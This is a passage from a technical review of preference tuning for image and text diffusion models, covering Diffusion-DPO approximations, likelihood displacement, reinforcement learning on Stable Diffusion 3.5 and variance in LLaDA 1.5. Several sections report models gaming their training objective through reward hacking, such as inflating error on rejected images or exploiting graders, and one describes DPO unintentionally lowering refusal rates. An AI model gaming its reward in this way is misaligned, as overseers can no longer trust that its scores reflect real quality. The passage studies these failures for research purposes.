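| Noise-prediction errors in place of step probabilities | Exact for Gaussian steps with equal variance, but an approximation once the weights are simplified |

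Because the approximations break the chain of inequalities, a low Diffusion-DPO loss does not guarantee a low loss with exact likelihoods.

### A lower loss with a worse winner

Suppose that both reference errors are 0.100 and the scale factor is 100. Before tuning, the tuned model equals the reference model and the loss is 0.693. After some tuning, its error is 0.105 on the winner and 0.130 on the loser. The expression inside $\sigma$ is now −100 × (0.005 − 0.030) = 2.5, and the loss has dropped to about 0.079, although the model reconstructs the winner worse than before. Very different changes would have led to the same loss:

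| State of the model | Error on winner | Error on loser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| Winner slightly worse, loser much worse | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.079 |
| Winner better, loser unchanged | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| Both better, winner more so | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the loss as binary classification, in which the model uses these errors to predict which picture was preferred. Such a classifier can identify the preferred picture in every pair without being good at generating either one.

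The model can also keep reducing the loss by increasing its error on the rejected image, because a squared error has no maximum. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) says that its text-to-image model inflated this error excessively, and describes this as reward hacking. The developers added terms to the loss that penalise large errors on both the preferred and the rejected image.

### Limiting the push from the loser

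*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image generator. During Diffusion-DPO training, the gap between winner and loser widened as intended, but the errors on both tended to rise. With prolonged training, the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

To find out when the loser harms the winner, they analysed a single small training step. Let $\mathcal{L}^w$ and $\mathcal{L}^l$ be half the increase in error over the reference model, for the winner and the loser. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}^w-\lambda\mathcal{L}^l$, where $\lambda=1$ corresponds to ordinary Diffusion-DPO. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the winner's loss changes by approximately

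$$\Delta\mathcal{L}^w\approx-\eta\big(\|\nabla\mathcal{L}^w\|^2-\lambda\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^w\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}^l\big).$$

If the two gradients point in unrelated or opposite directions, the winner improves. If they point in similar directions and the loser's is large, the step that worsens the loser also worsens the winner. Suppose $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}^w\|^2$ is 4 and the dot product of the two gradients is 6. With $\lambda=1$, the winner's loss rises by $2\eta$. It does not rise if $\lambda$ is at most 4/6, or about 0.67.

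Fu and colleagues therefore rescale the loser's gradient at every step. Comparing gradients over all the network's parameters increased training time by about 72%, so they compare gradients at the network's output instead, $g^w$ and $g^l$, and set

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}}=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the product in the denominator is zero or negative, they leave the loser's gradient unchanged. The "safe" in the name refers to the winner's reconstruction error and has nothing to do with harmful content. The setting $\mu$ adds a margin for the error of the shortcut. They used 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which in the example would cut the loser's weight to about 0.07.

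The method lowered the winner's error early in training and kept it low. The loser's error also fell, as in the last row of the example above. The following scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from automatic graders. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward predict human preferences, and the aesthetic score rates how a picture looks, regardless of the prompt.

| Training | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
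|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 5.87 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning on the winning images alone beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO on every score and roughly matched the safeguarded version. One likely reason is that the winning images are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make. Jiang and colleagues note that the images in the usual preference datasets are generally better than this model's own. Much of this model's improvement may therefore come from imitating good images rather than comparing them with bad ones.

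Results on SDXL, a larger and stronger model, fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on winners made all its scores worse, while Diffusion-DPO raised HPS from 0.2900 to 0.2927. Adding the safeguard raised HPS only slightly further, to 0.2938, and slightly lowered the aesthetic score. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, ordinary DPO raised HPS only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while the safeguarded version raised it to 0.3082.

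The guarantee holds only for small steps, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and the output-space shortcut can be noisy or biased. The safeguard also does not change the likelihood bound, which uses the same four errors from the same noised images. Its success therefore shows that much of the damage came from how training balanced the winning image against the losing one, not from the quality of the likelihood estimate.

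### The same fault with exact likelihoods

Language models with exact likelihoods show the same fault. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call its cause gradient entanglement. They found that one DPO step changes the winner's log-likelihood by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|\nabla\log\pi_w\|^2-\nabla\log\pi_w\cdot\nabla\log\pi_l\big),$$

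where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ abbreviate the likelihoods of winner and loser and $C$ is positive. This is the formula behind the image safeguard with $\lambda=1$ and exact log-likelihoods in place of denoising errors. If the product of the gradients exceeds the squared length of the winner's gradient, the winner becomes less likely even as its lead over the loser grows. In training on summaries of Reddit posts, the two log-likelihoods rose and fell together. Some runs ended with both higher and others with both lower.

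*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both the winner and the loser fall on test data as well as training data. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in vision-language models, which write text answers about images, DPO raised the winner's implicit reward ($\beta$ times its log-likelihood ratio to the reference model) early in training, but that reward later sank to about +2. The loser's fell to −25, so nearly all of the final margin of 27 came from lowering the loser's reward.

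In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) investigated where the lost probability goes in an effect they call likelihood displacement. They trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely. DPO amplifies the difference between the two trained words, and because the words are so similar, that difference contains little of their shared meaning.

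The same effect can damage safety. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, then trained them with DPO to favour refusals. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, even though it was meant only to encourage refusals.

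To identify the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal representations over the tokens of the winner and of the loser. Writing these sums as $a_w$ and $a_l$, they score each pair by

$$a_w\cdot a_l-\|a_w\|^2.$$

A high score means the two answers are similar in the way that matters for displacement. The score has the same structure as the entanglement condition, with representations in place of gradients. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented refusal rates from falling. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers to the training loss also prevented this, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

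Similarity between winner and loser also causes problems in diffusion models. *DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video generation, made both members of a pair by adding noise to the same real video and regenerating it. The aim was to give both the same structure and motion, so that comparisons would focus on visual flaws. But the loser's training signal tended to dominate in the parts that still matched the real video, which pushed the model to unlearn real data.

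The objective that DPO and Diffusion-DPO share may be a further cause. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If $t$ is an answer's probability relative to the reference model, this penalty depends on $t\log t$, which is smallest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. If, for every answer in the dataset, some answer outside it has at least as high a reward, the best solution gives every answer in the dataset, including the winner, at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. They propose replacing $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the change reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

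The same decline can occur with exact likelihoods, so a worsening winner in an image model is not evidence that the bound caused it. The bound could still make the decline worse, but none of these experiments trained one model both ways. The squared error is one plausible aggravating factor. *Reg-DPO* (2025), another paper on video, derives a gradient in which the loser's contribution is proportional to the model's current error on it, so the push away from the loser can strengthen as the loser gets worse. For a text token, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit never exceeds 1. In both cases, the factor $\sigma(-s_\theta)$ eventually weakens the update once the pair's score is high. This difference between image and text models comes from the Gaussian form of the denoising steps, not from the gap between the bound and the exact likelihood.

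### What a closer estimate of the path buys

Li and colleagues tried to improve the estimate itself. They run a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image (DDIM inversion) instead of adding random noise to it. The sampler normally predicts the noise in $y_t$ and uses the prediction to calculate $y_{t-1}$. Reversing this step requires the noise prediction for $y_t$ before $y_t$ is known, so the method uses the prediction for $y_{t-1}$ instead. With many small steps, the two predictions are nearly equal, and the recovered path is close to one the model would have followed to generate the image.

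They also simplify the loss. On such a path, they argue, the four errors reduce to two quantities, the distance between the tuned and the reference model's noise predictions on the winner's path and the same distance on the loser's. They trained on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image preferences, and obtained these scores, where CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt:

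| Model and training | PickScore | CLIP | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no preference tuning | 0.223 | 0.334 | 6.07 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.227 | 0.340 | 6.05 |
| SDXL, Inversion-DPO | 0.232 | 0.341 | 6.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, no preference tuning | 0.207 | 0.320 | 5.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.212 | 0.324 | 5.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Inversion-DPO | 0.212 | 0.325 | 5.74 |

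On SDXL, Inversion-DPO improved PickScore over the untuned model by about twice as much as Diffusion-DPO did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods were practically equal. IterComp, which learns from reward models, matched Inversion-DPO's PickScore on SDXL. In a user study, people preferred Inversion-DPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 72.67% of the time, and to those of untuned SDXL 66.53% of the time. The larger margin over Diffusion-DPO than over the untuned model suggests that these raters saw little benefit in Diffusion-DPO.

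The method also needed fewer training steps. With a 20-step inversion, it reached a PickScore of 0.2247 after 1,000 training steps, while the researchers' own run of Diffusion-DPO needed 2,000 to reach 0.2245. That run scored below the officially released model's 0.227, a gap the researchers attribute to limited hardware. The step counts somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because each inversion requires extra passes through the network.

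More accurate paths went with better pictures. As the number of inversion steps rose from 20 to 40 to 80, PickScore on SDXL rose from 0.228 to 0.229 to 0.232. This is the best evidence here that the quality of the estimate matters, since the loss stayed the same. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is less clear because both the path and the form of the loss changed.

Inversion-DPO still does not compute an exact likelihood. It replaces an average over many possible paths with a single path, which it recovers only approximately. Its derivation also requires paths from the tuned model, but the training pipeline, as described, takes them from the reference model. The two models' paths are identical at the start of tuning and can diverge later.

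### Generalisation and removable guidance

Jiang and colleagues studied a different weakness of Diffusion-DPO, its tendency to fit the training pairs too closely. They built a toy dataset of points on a plane, scattered around eight centres, and labelled half of the clusters good and half bad. A small diffusion model tuned with Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and with long training it overfitted and collapsed onto part of the good region. The experiment did not include a comparison with exact-likelihood tuning, so either overfitting to the pairs or error in the bound could equally explain the result.

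Their remedy acts during sampling. Classifier-free guidance is a standard way to make pictures follow a prompt more closely, by exaggerating the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. They apply it to preferences:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{tuned}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A weight of $w=1$ gives the tuned model, and a larger weight amplifies the changes from tuning. A lightly tuned model can therefore have a strong effect without training long enough to overfit. A second version replaces the DPO loss with the ordinary denoising loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on winners and another on losers, then adds the weighted difference between their predictions to the reference prediction.

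Across two sets of prompts and six automatic graders, images from SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO beat the untuned model's images 65.2% of the time on average. Guidance with a lightly tuned model raised this to 70.3%, and the version with separate copies reached 70.8%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the corresponding win rates were 63.8%, 63.7% and 68.8%, so guidance alone did not help there. The guided models also produced more varied images. But the Diffusion-DPO models were released checkpoints trained at an effective learning rate about 21 times higher, so the guided models' lower rate may account for part of the difference.

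Scores improved up to a weight of about 6 and then declined. Setting the weight to zero restores the original model. Because the method places the alignment in a separate component, anyone who controls the sampler can turn it off. The same would apply to a similar method with exact likelihoods.

### Picture quality and depth

The image experiments measured the quality of finished pictures made from ordinary prompts. They did not test whether preferences survive an attack or further training, as researchers do when they apply Diffusion-DPO to safety, nor did they compare tuned and untuned models at each denoising step. Razin and colleagues found that refusals fell, which does concern safety, but they used plain harmful requests and exact likelihoods. In that case DPO failed to instil refusal, which is a different problem from instilling it only superficially.

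The derivation gives some reason to expect that changes in an image model are less confined than in a language model. DPO with exact likelihoods depends only on the total log-likelihood, whereas Diffusion-DPO uses Jensen's inequality to get a separate loss at each noise level. In the example with scores of 4 and −2, the high score at one timestep could not make up for the wrong ordering at the other. This bound may therefore spread the preference over more of the denoising process than the exact loss would. The effect would be weak at very high noise levels, where winner and loser look almost the same, and simplified weights can favour some timesteps over others.

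## Two ways of estimating likelihood in reinforcement learning for Stable Diffusion 3.5

Diffusion-DPO learns from fixed pairs of pictures. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new pictures throughout training, an automatic grader scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers know every noisy image that led to each picture, so they can use a trajectory-based estimate instead of the bound. Choi and colleagues compared the two in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator with 2.5 billion parameters.

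### The path and the picture

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow-matching model, a close relative of the diffusion models described so far. Training mixes a finished image $y_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ according to a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$y_t=(1-t)\,y_0+t\,\epsilon.$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $v=\epsilon-y_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards.

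This sampler is normally deterministic, so its steps have no useful probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding random noise at every step and adjusting the direction of travel to compensate, so that the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. Each step then follows a Gaussian distribution. The network determines its mean, and the developer sets its variance. The trajectory-based estimate adds up the logarithms of these step probabilities:

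$$\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_{t_{i-1}}\mid y_{t_i},x).$$

Suppose that at one step the model predicts a mean of 0.50 for a pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.60. If the finished picture scores well, training might move the mean to 0.56. The log-probability of that step then rises by 0.42, which makes the step about 1.5 times as likely.

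Every term in the sum is exact, but the total covers only one of the many paths that end in the image. Choi and colleagues treat the difference as a constant that does not affect training, provided the sampler adds a specific amount of noise. Their stochastic runs added less noise, so this justification applies only approximately to those runs.

The bound-based estimate ignores the path. As in Diffusion-DPO, it adds fresh noise to the finished image and measures the network's error, here in predicting the velocity:

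$$\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\approx-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(y_t,t,x)-v\|^2\big].$$

The function $w(t)$ sets the weight of each noise level. If an update reduces the weighted error on a picture from 0.80 to 0.70, the picture's estimated log-likelihood rises by 0.10, which multiplies its estimated likelihood by about 1.1. This estimate works with any sampler.

The two estimates are closely related. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge et al., 2025) proves that maximising a step probability, which the trajectory-based estimate uses, amounts to training the network to denoise towards the next, slightly less noisy image on the path. The bound-based estimate trains it to denoise towards the finished image. Both have the same optimum on average, but the noisy target increases the variance of the training signal. The proof leaves out the error from taking steps of finite size.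 In ordinary image training on two small datasets, the noisy targets also led to slower learning. On this account, the trajectory-based estimate mainly slows training, and there is no reason to expect it to teach the model something different.

### The experiment

Choi and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Anyone with the weights can remove this tuning by leaving out the matrices, whichever likelihood estimate was used. In each round, the model generated 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. The reward was GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check whether a picture shows the right objects in the right number, colours and positions.

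Their basic loss, called exact policy gradient, compares each picture's reward with the average for its prompt. It raises the estimated likelihood of pictures above the average and lowers that of pictures below it, with the usual KL penalty. With this loss, they obtained the following scores:

| Estimate | Sampler in training | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
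|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Stochastic | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.301 | 0.240 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
| Trajectory | Stochastic, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 0.308 | 0.263 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
| Bound | Stochastic | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.297 | 0.252 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
| Bound | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 0.304 | 0.281 | 5.33 | 1.19 |

PickScore is on a scale 100 times larger here than in the earlier tables. With the same stochastic sampler and no guidance, the trajectory-based run scored higher on GenEval, CLIPScore and ImageReward, and the bound-based run scored higher on the other three. The bound did clearly better only with the deterministic sampler, which the trajectory-based estimate cannot use.

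Even the comparison between samplers is partly confounded. Only the bound-based run with stochastic sampling needed a cap on the size of its updates to stay stable, and it made one update per round instead of two. With a second loss, which also penalises large departures from the model that generated the current pictures, the bound-based runs reached 0.96 with either sampler.

The final scores in Choi and colleagues' study do not establish their conclusion that the likelihood estimate matters much more than the loss. GenEval scores for the bound-based stochastic runs ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 across losses, while changing the estimate under the basic loss changed the score by only 0.02. Choi and colleagues also tested the trajectory-based estimate with just one of their four losses. Their results on training efficiency support the conclusion better.

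### What the bound saves

The researchers measured how many GPU hours each method needed to reach a GenEval score of 0.95:

| Method | Estimate | Sampler in training | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the extra penalty | Bound | Deterministic | 90 |
| Regression loss | Bound | Deterministic | 102 |
| Flow-GRPO | Trajectory | Stochastic, with guidance | 423 |
| Basic loss | Trajectory | Stochastic | 750 |

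The last figure is probably too low, because the researchers list a score of only 0.93 for those runs.

The bound with deterministic sampling was 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, but with stochastic sampling it was only 1.24 times as fast. Both versions needed a similar number of prompts, far fewer than the trajectory-based methods, but the stochastic version took 40 steps to generate a usable picture, while the deterministic one took 10. The bound therefore made learning more efficient per picture, but most of the saving in computing time came from the faster deterministic sampler that it allowed.

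Choi and colleagues also report that their method is twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, describe as likelihood-free. DiffusionNFT converts each picture's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$r\,\|v_\theta^{+}-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-}-v\|^2.$$

In the simplest setting, $v_\theta^{+}$ is the network's new prediction and $v_\theta^{-}$ is its mirror image across the old prediction. Training on a good picture moves the new prediction towards that picture's velocity. Training on a bad picture moves the mirror image towards that picture's velocity instead, which moves the new prediction away from it. When the researchers removed the term for bad pictures, rewards collapsed almost immediately, although training on good samples alone works well for language models.

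The method never computes a likelihood, but like the bound-based estimate, it adds fresh noise to a finished image and uses the error in the predicted velocity. Its success is further evidence that training on finished images works well, but it does not show that likelihood is irrelevant.

The reported speed-ups vary too much between papers to be treated as properties of the methods. Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, while Choi and colleagues' figures imply a factor of about 2.3. Xue and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.98 for their own method, which weights the ordinary denoising loss by reward, but Choi and colleagues got 0.89 when they ran it without guidance.

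### The weighting closest to the bound trained worst

A bound-based estimate is a true likelihood bound only with the right weights. Choi and colleagues compared three weightings. Path-KL weighting, $w(t)=(1-t)/t$, comes from the original derivation of the bound, and Xue and colleagues give the same formula. Simple weighting sets $w(t)=1$. Adaptive weighting increases with the noise level and divides each squared error by the error's current size, so that a few large errors cannot dominate.

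They tested each weighting in two versions, one that used a single noise level per estimate and one that averaged over all the levels. Both path-KL versions trained unstably, and the other four trained well. Averaging approximates the expectation more closely, but it gave about the same results as a single level, though with half as many updates per round. So variance from the choice of noise level probably wasn't what limited training here, and it doesn't explain why path-KL failed.

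Path-KL weighting concentrates on nearly finished images. With ten evenly spaced noise levels, the least noisy receives 47% of the total weight and pure noise receives none. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in DiffusionNFT, where training collapsed with $w(t)=1-t$, which also favours low noise, and became more stable when noisy images received more weight. A plausible reason is that GenEval rewards the correct number and position of objects, which the early, noisy steps largely determine.

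The most accurate weighting for the standard bound was the least useful for training. The other weightings may be accurate estimates of something slightly different, so this does not mean that inaccuracy helps. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023) proves that a weighting gives a bound on the likelihood of images with added noise if its ratio to the standard bound's weighting rises steadily with $t$. Simple weighting meets this condition because dividing 1 by $(1-t)/t$ gives $t/(1-t)$, which rises with $t$. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (Shi and Titsias, 2025) derives reweighted losses from a series of bounds that are tighter than the standard one. Neither result covers adaptive weighting, which changes with the model's errors.

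Choi and colleagues did not check any of their estimates against an exact likelihood. They call an estimator high-quality on the evidence that it trains the model well. If effective training depended on accuracy, path-KL weighting should at least have been competitive.

The weighting also complicates the main comparison. Putting the sampler's noise schedule into the Gaussian step probabilities gives the trajectory-based estimate weights proportional to $(1-t)/t$, the same as path-KL. The bound-based runs there used adaptive weighting, so switching from trajectory to bound also moved the emphasis from nearly finished images to noisy ones. The weights cannot explain everything, because the trajectory-based runs did not collapse.

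The weighting may matter more to the depth of alignment than the estimate's accuracy does. It influences which denoising steps training changes most, and so whether the change is confined to a small part of the process. None of these researchers tested this by comparing the tuned and untuned models step by step.

### Checking for reward hacking

Choi and colleagues say that their method reaches its scores without reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grader instead of making better pictures. Scores that were not part of the reward offer a way to check. The following models, apart from the untrained one, trained on GenEval alone:

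| Model | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without guidance | 0.24 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Bound, main reported run | 0.96 | 22.85 | 0.289 | 5.33 | 1.26 |
| Bound, average of three runs | 0.95 | 22.55 | 0.269 | 5.35 | not reported |

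The untrained model with guidance is the fairer baseline, because the researchers evaluated GenEval with guidance. Against that baseline, the main run improved every score except the aesthetic one, which hardly changed. The average over three runs is less favourable, and its HPSv2.1 score is slightly below the untrained model's. The researchers also do not make clear whether they scored the trained and untrained models on the same prompts. These figures make severe reward hacking unlikely, but they do not show a general improvement in quality.

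Better evidence comes from objects left out of training. The bound-based model scored 0.93 on these, compared with 0.90 for Flow-GRPO and 0.64 for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues also trained their model to draw two to four objects and then asked for five or six. It succeeded 48% of the time, up from 13%. The models had learnt something about composing pictures that applied beyond the training prompts.

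Liu and colleagues also show that this can easily go wrong. They used the trajectory-based estimate to train both with and without the KL penalty. DeQA is an automatic grader of image quality.

| Training on GenEval | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Without the KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| With the KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

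The GenEval score does not reflect the damage. The estimate was the same, so the difference came from the penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports a similar effect in the newer FLUX.2 klein, where a moderate KL penalty reduced reward hacking early in training and slightly improved the final result.

The way rewards are converted into updates can also cause reward hacking. Flow-GRPO and the similar method DanceGRPO divide each picture's advantage over its group by the spread of rewards in the group. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that rewards of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 then produce the same updates as 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the smaller differences may be noise in the grader. When they trained FLUX.1 Dev with DanceGRPO, its GenEval score, which was not the reward,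 fell to 0.54, from the 0.66 that other researchers report for the untrained model. A version that gives small advantages less influence reached 0.67.

Using a bound does not prevent such damage. When Choi and colleagues used Xue and colleagues' bound-based method to train the model to render text, ImageReward fell to −0.13 and the aesthetic score to 4.53. The method from Choi's group did much better on the same task, but its reward included three preference scores as well as text accuracy.

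### Pictures that all look alike

Training can also reduce a model's variety without lowering its quality. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, quality scores did not fall, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this but required longer training. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this loss of variety preference mode collapse and introduces a benchmark for it.

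*DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports nearly identical faces and viewpoints, and traces them to graders that score each picture separately. If one kind of portrait gets the highest score, the model can maximise its reward by producing that portrait every time. *GARDO* (2025) measures variety by converting the pictures for a prompt into vectors $e_i$ and averaging, over all pairs,

$$1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}.$$

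Identical pictures score zero on this diversity measure. A model can also be trained to do well on such a measure, so *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which uses one diversity measure in training, evaluates the results with three others.

Choi and colleagues did not measure diversity, and they acknowledge that doing so would strengthen their conclusions. Their claim about reward hacking therefore does not cover loss of diversity, one of its best-documented forms.

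### Is reward hacking superficial alignment?

Reward hacking resembles the refusals of language models because in both cases the model learns the easiest way to earn the reward. A refusal's first words are often enough to satisfy the training objective, and a glossy style or an exaggerated feature can be enough to get a high score from an image grader. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a wide range of rewards gave high scores to unrealistic pictures full of artifacts, so the problem is not limited to one grader.

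But this failure is not shallow in any of the three senses used here. If a model's pictures all share one style, tuning has changed almost everything the model produces, so the change is not confined. The failure also appears on ordinary prompts, without an attacker or further training. A model that hacks its reward has learnt the wrong thing, but it may have learnt it deeply. The failure is also not specific to inexact likelihoods, since *DiverseGRPO* notes that language models lose diversity under the same kind of reinforcement learning.

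Using a KL penalty to prevent reward hacking might make alignment shallower. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original, which could also make the original behaviour easier to recover. This is untested.

GenEval tests a skill and involves no forbidden content for an attacker to extract, so the rewards that Choi and colleagues measured cannot show whether alignment resists bypass attempts. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists safety alignment that withstands adversarial prompts as an open problem for image models generally. The trajectory-based and bound-based models would suit a test of durability because their GenEval scores were so close. Researchers could fine-tune both on ordinary pictures and measure how quickly each loses its GenEval gains.

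## LLaDA 1.5: a text diffusion model tuned on noisy likelihood estimates

LLaDA 1.5 is a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues made it by applying DPO to an earlier model, LLaDA 8B Instruct, using estimated likelihood bounds in place of exact log-likelihoods. They also trained versions from the same starting model and preference pairs, changing only how they drew the random samples used in the estimates. Comparing these versions comes close to isolating the effect of estimator variance.

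### Four noisy estimates in one score

To estimate the bound for an answer of $L$ tokens, the researchers choose a random number $l$ between 1 and $L$, mask that many tokens at random, and have the model predict them from the rest. If $\tilde{y}$ is the partly masked answer, one draw gives

$$\hat{B}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{masked}}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \tilde{y},x).$$

The factor $L/l$ scales the sum up to the length of the whole answer. The average over all possible draws equals the likelihood bound, but single draws vary widely. Suppose a draw masks one token of a 100-token answer, so its log-probability is multiplied by 100. The estimate is about −5 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.95, and about −300 if the probability is 0.05.

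Four of these estimates replace the four log-likelihoods in the preference score. The estimated score $\hat{s}_\theta$ only adds and subtracts them, so it is unbiased, meaning that its average over the draws is the score that exact bounds would give. The loss is still biased, because a draw that makes the score too low raises the loss more than one that makes it too high by the same amount lowers it.

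Suppose the true score is 1 and the noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The estimated score is then 3 or −1, and the loss is 0.049 or 1.313. The average loss is 0.681, more than twice the correct loss of 0.313.

A constant error in the loss would not affect training, but the noise also changes each pair's weight in the update, $\sigma(-s_\theta)$:

| True score | Estimated scores | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise | Weight without noise | Average weight with noise |
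|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correctly ordered) | 3 or −1 | 0.313 | 0.681 | 0.269 | 0.389 |
| −1 (wrongly ordered) | 1 or −3 | 1.313 | 1.681 | 0.731 | 0.611 |

The wrongly ordered pair has 2.7 times the weight of the correctly ordered one without noise, but only 1.6 times with it. Noise thus weakens DPO's emphasis on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. If the noise were very large, every pair would have an average weight of about one half.

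But the average weight doesn't fully determine the average update. Each update multiplies the weight by the gradient of the score, and both come from the same random draws. Suppose that in the first row of the table the gradient always points in the same direction, but has a length of 0.5 when the estimated score is 3 and 1.5 when it is −1. The average update is then 0.560. If the lengths are swapped, it is 0.218. The noise-free update would be 0.269, so noise can make the model learn too much or too little from the same pair, depending on how the weight and the gradient vary together.

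### A limit on the error

Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated score limits both kinds of damage to the loss. If $\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}_\theta)$ is the variance over the random draws for one pair, then

$$|\text{bias of the loss}|\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}_\theta)}\Big],\qquad \text{added variance per pair}\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}_\theta)\big],$$

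where the averages run over preference pairs. The proof uses the fact that the slope of $\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1, so an error in the score cannot produce a larger error in the loss. A similar result holds for the gradient, with an additional term for the variance of the score's own gradient.

These limits are loose. In the example, the variance of the score is 4, so the theorem allows a bias of up to 2 and an added variance of up to 16. The actual values are 0.37 and 0.40. The theorem guarantees that training on low-variance estimates stays close to training on exact bounds, but it doesn't show that noisy estimates do much harm. It also doesn't cover the bound gap, whose size other researchers dispute.

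### Three ways to reduce the noise

Zhu and colleagues combine three remedies in a method they call variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO).

The simplest way to reduce the variance of each estimate is to draw more samples for each bound. Drawing eight samples instead of one cuts the variance to an eighth but takes about eight times as much compute.

VRPO also spreads the samples over as many timesteps as possible. A timestep sets how much of the answer the model has to restore, and a developer can draw several different masks at the same timestep. With $n_t$ timesteps and $n_m$ masks at each, the variance of the estimated bound is

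$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{B})=\frac{V_t}{n_t}+\frac{V_m}{n_t\,n_m}.$$

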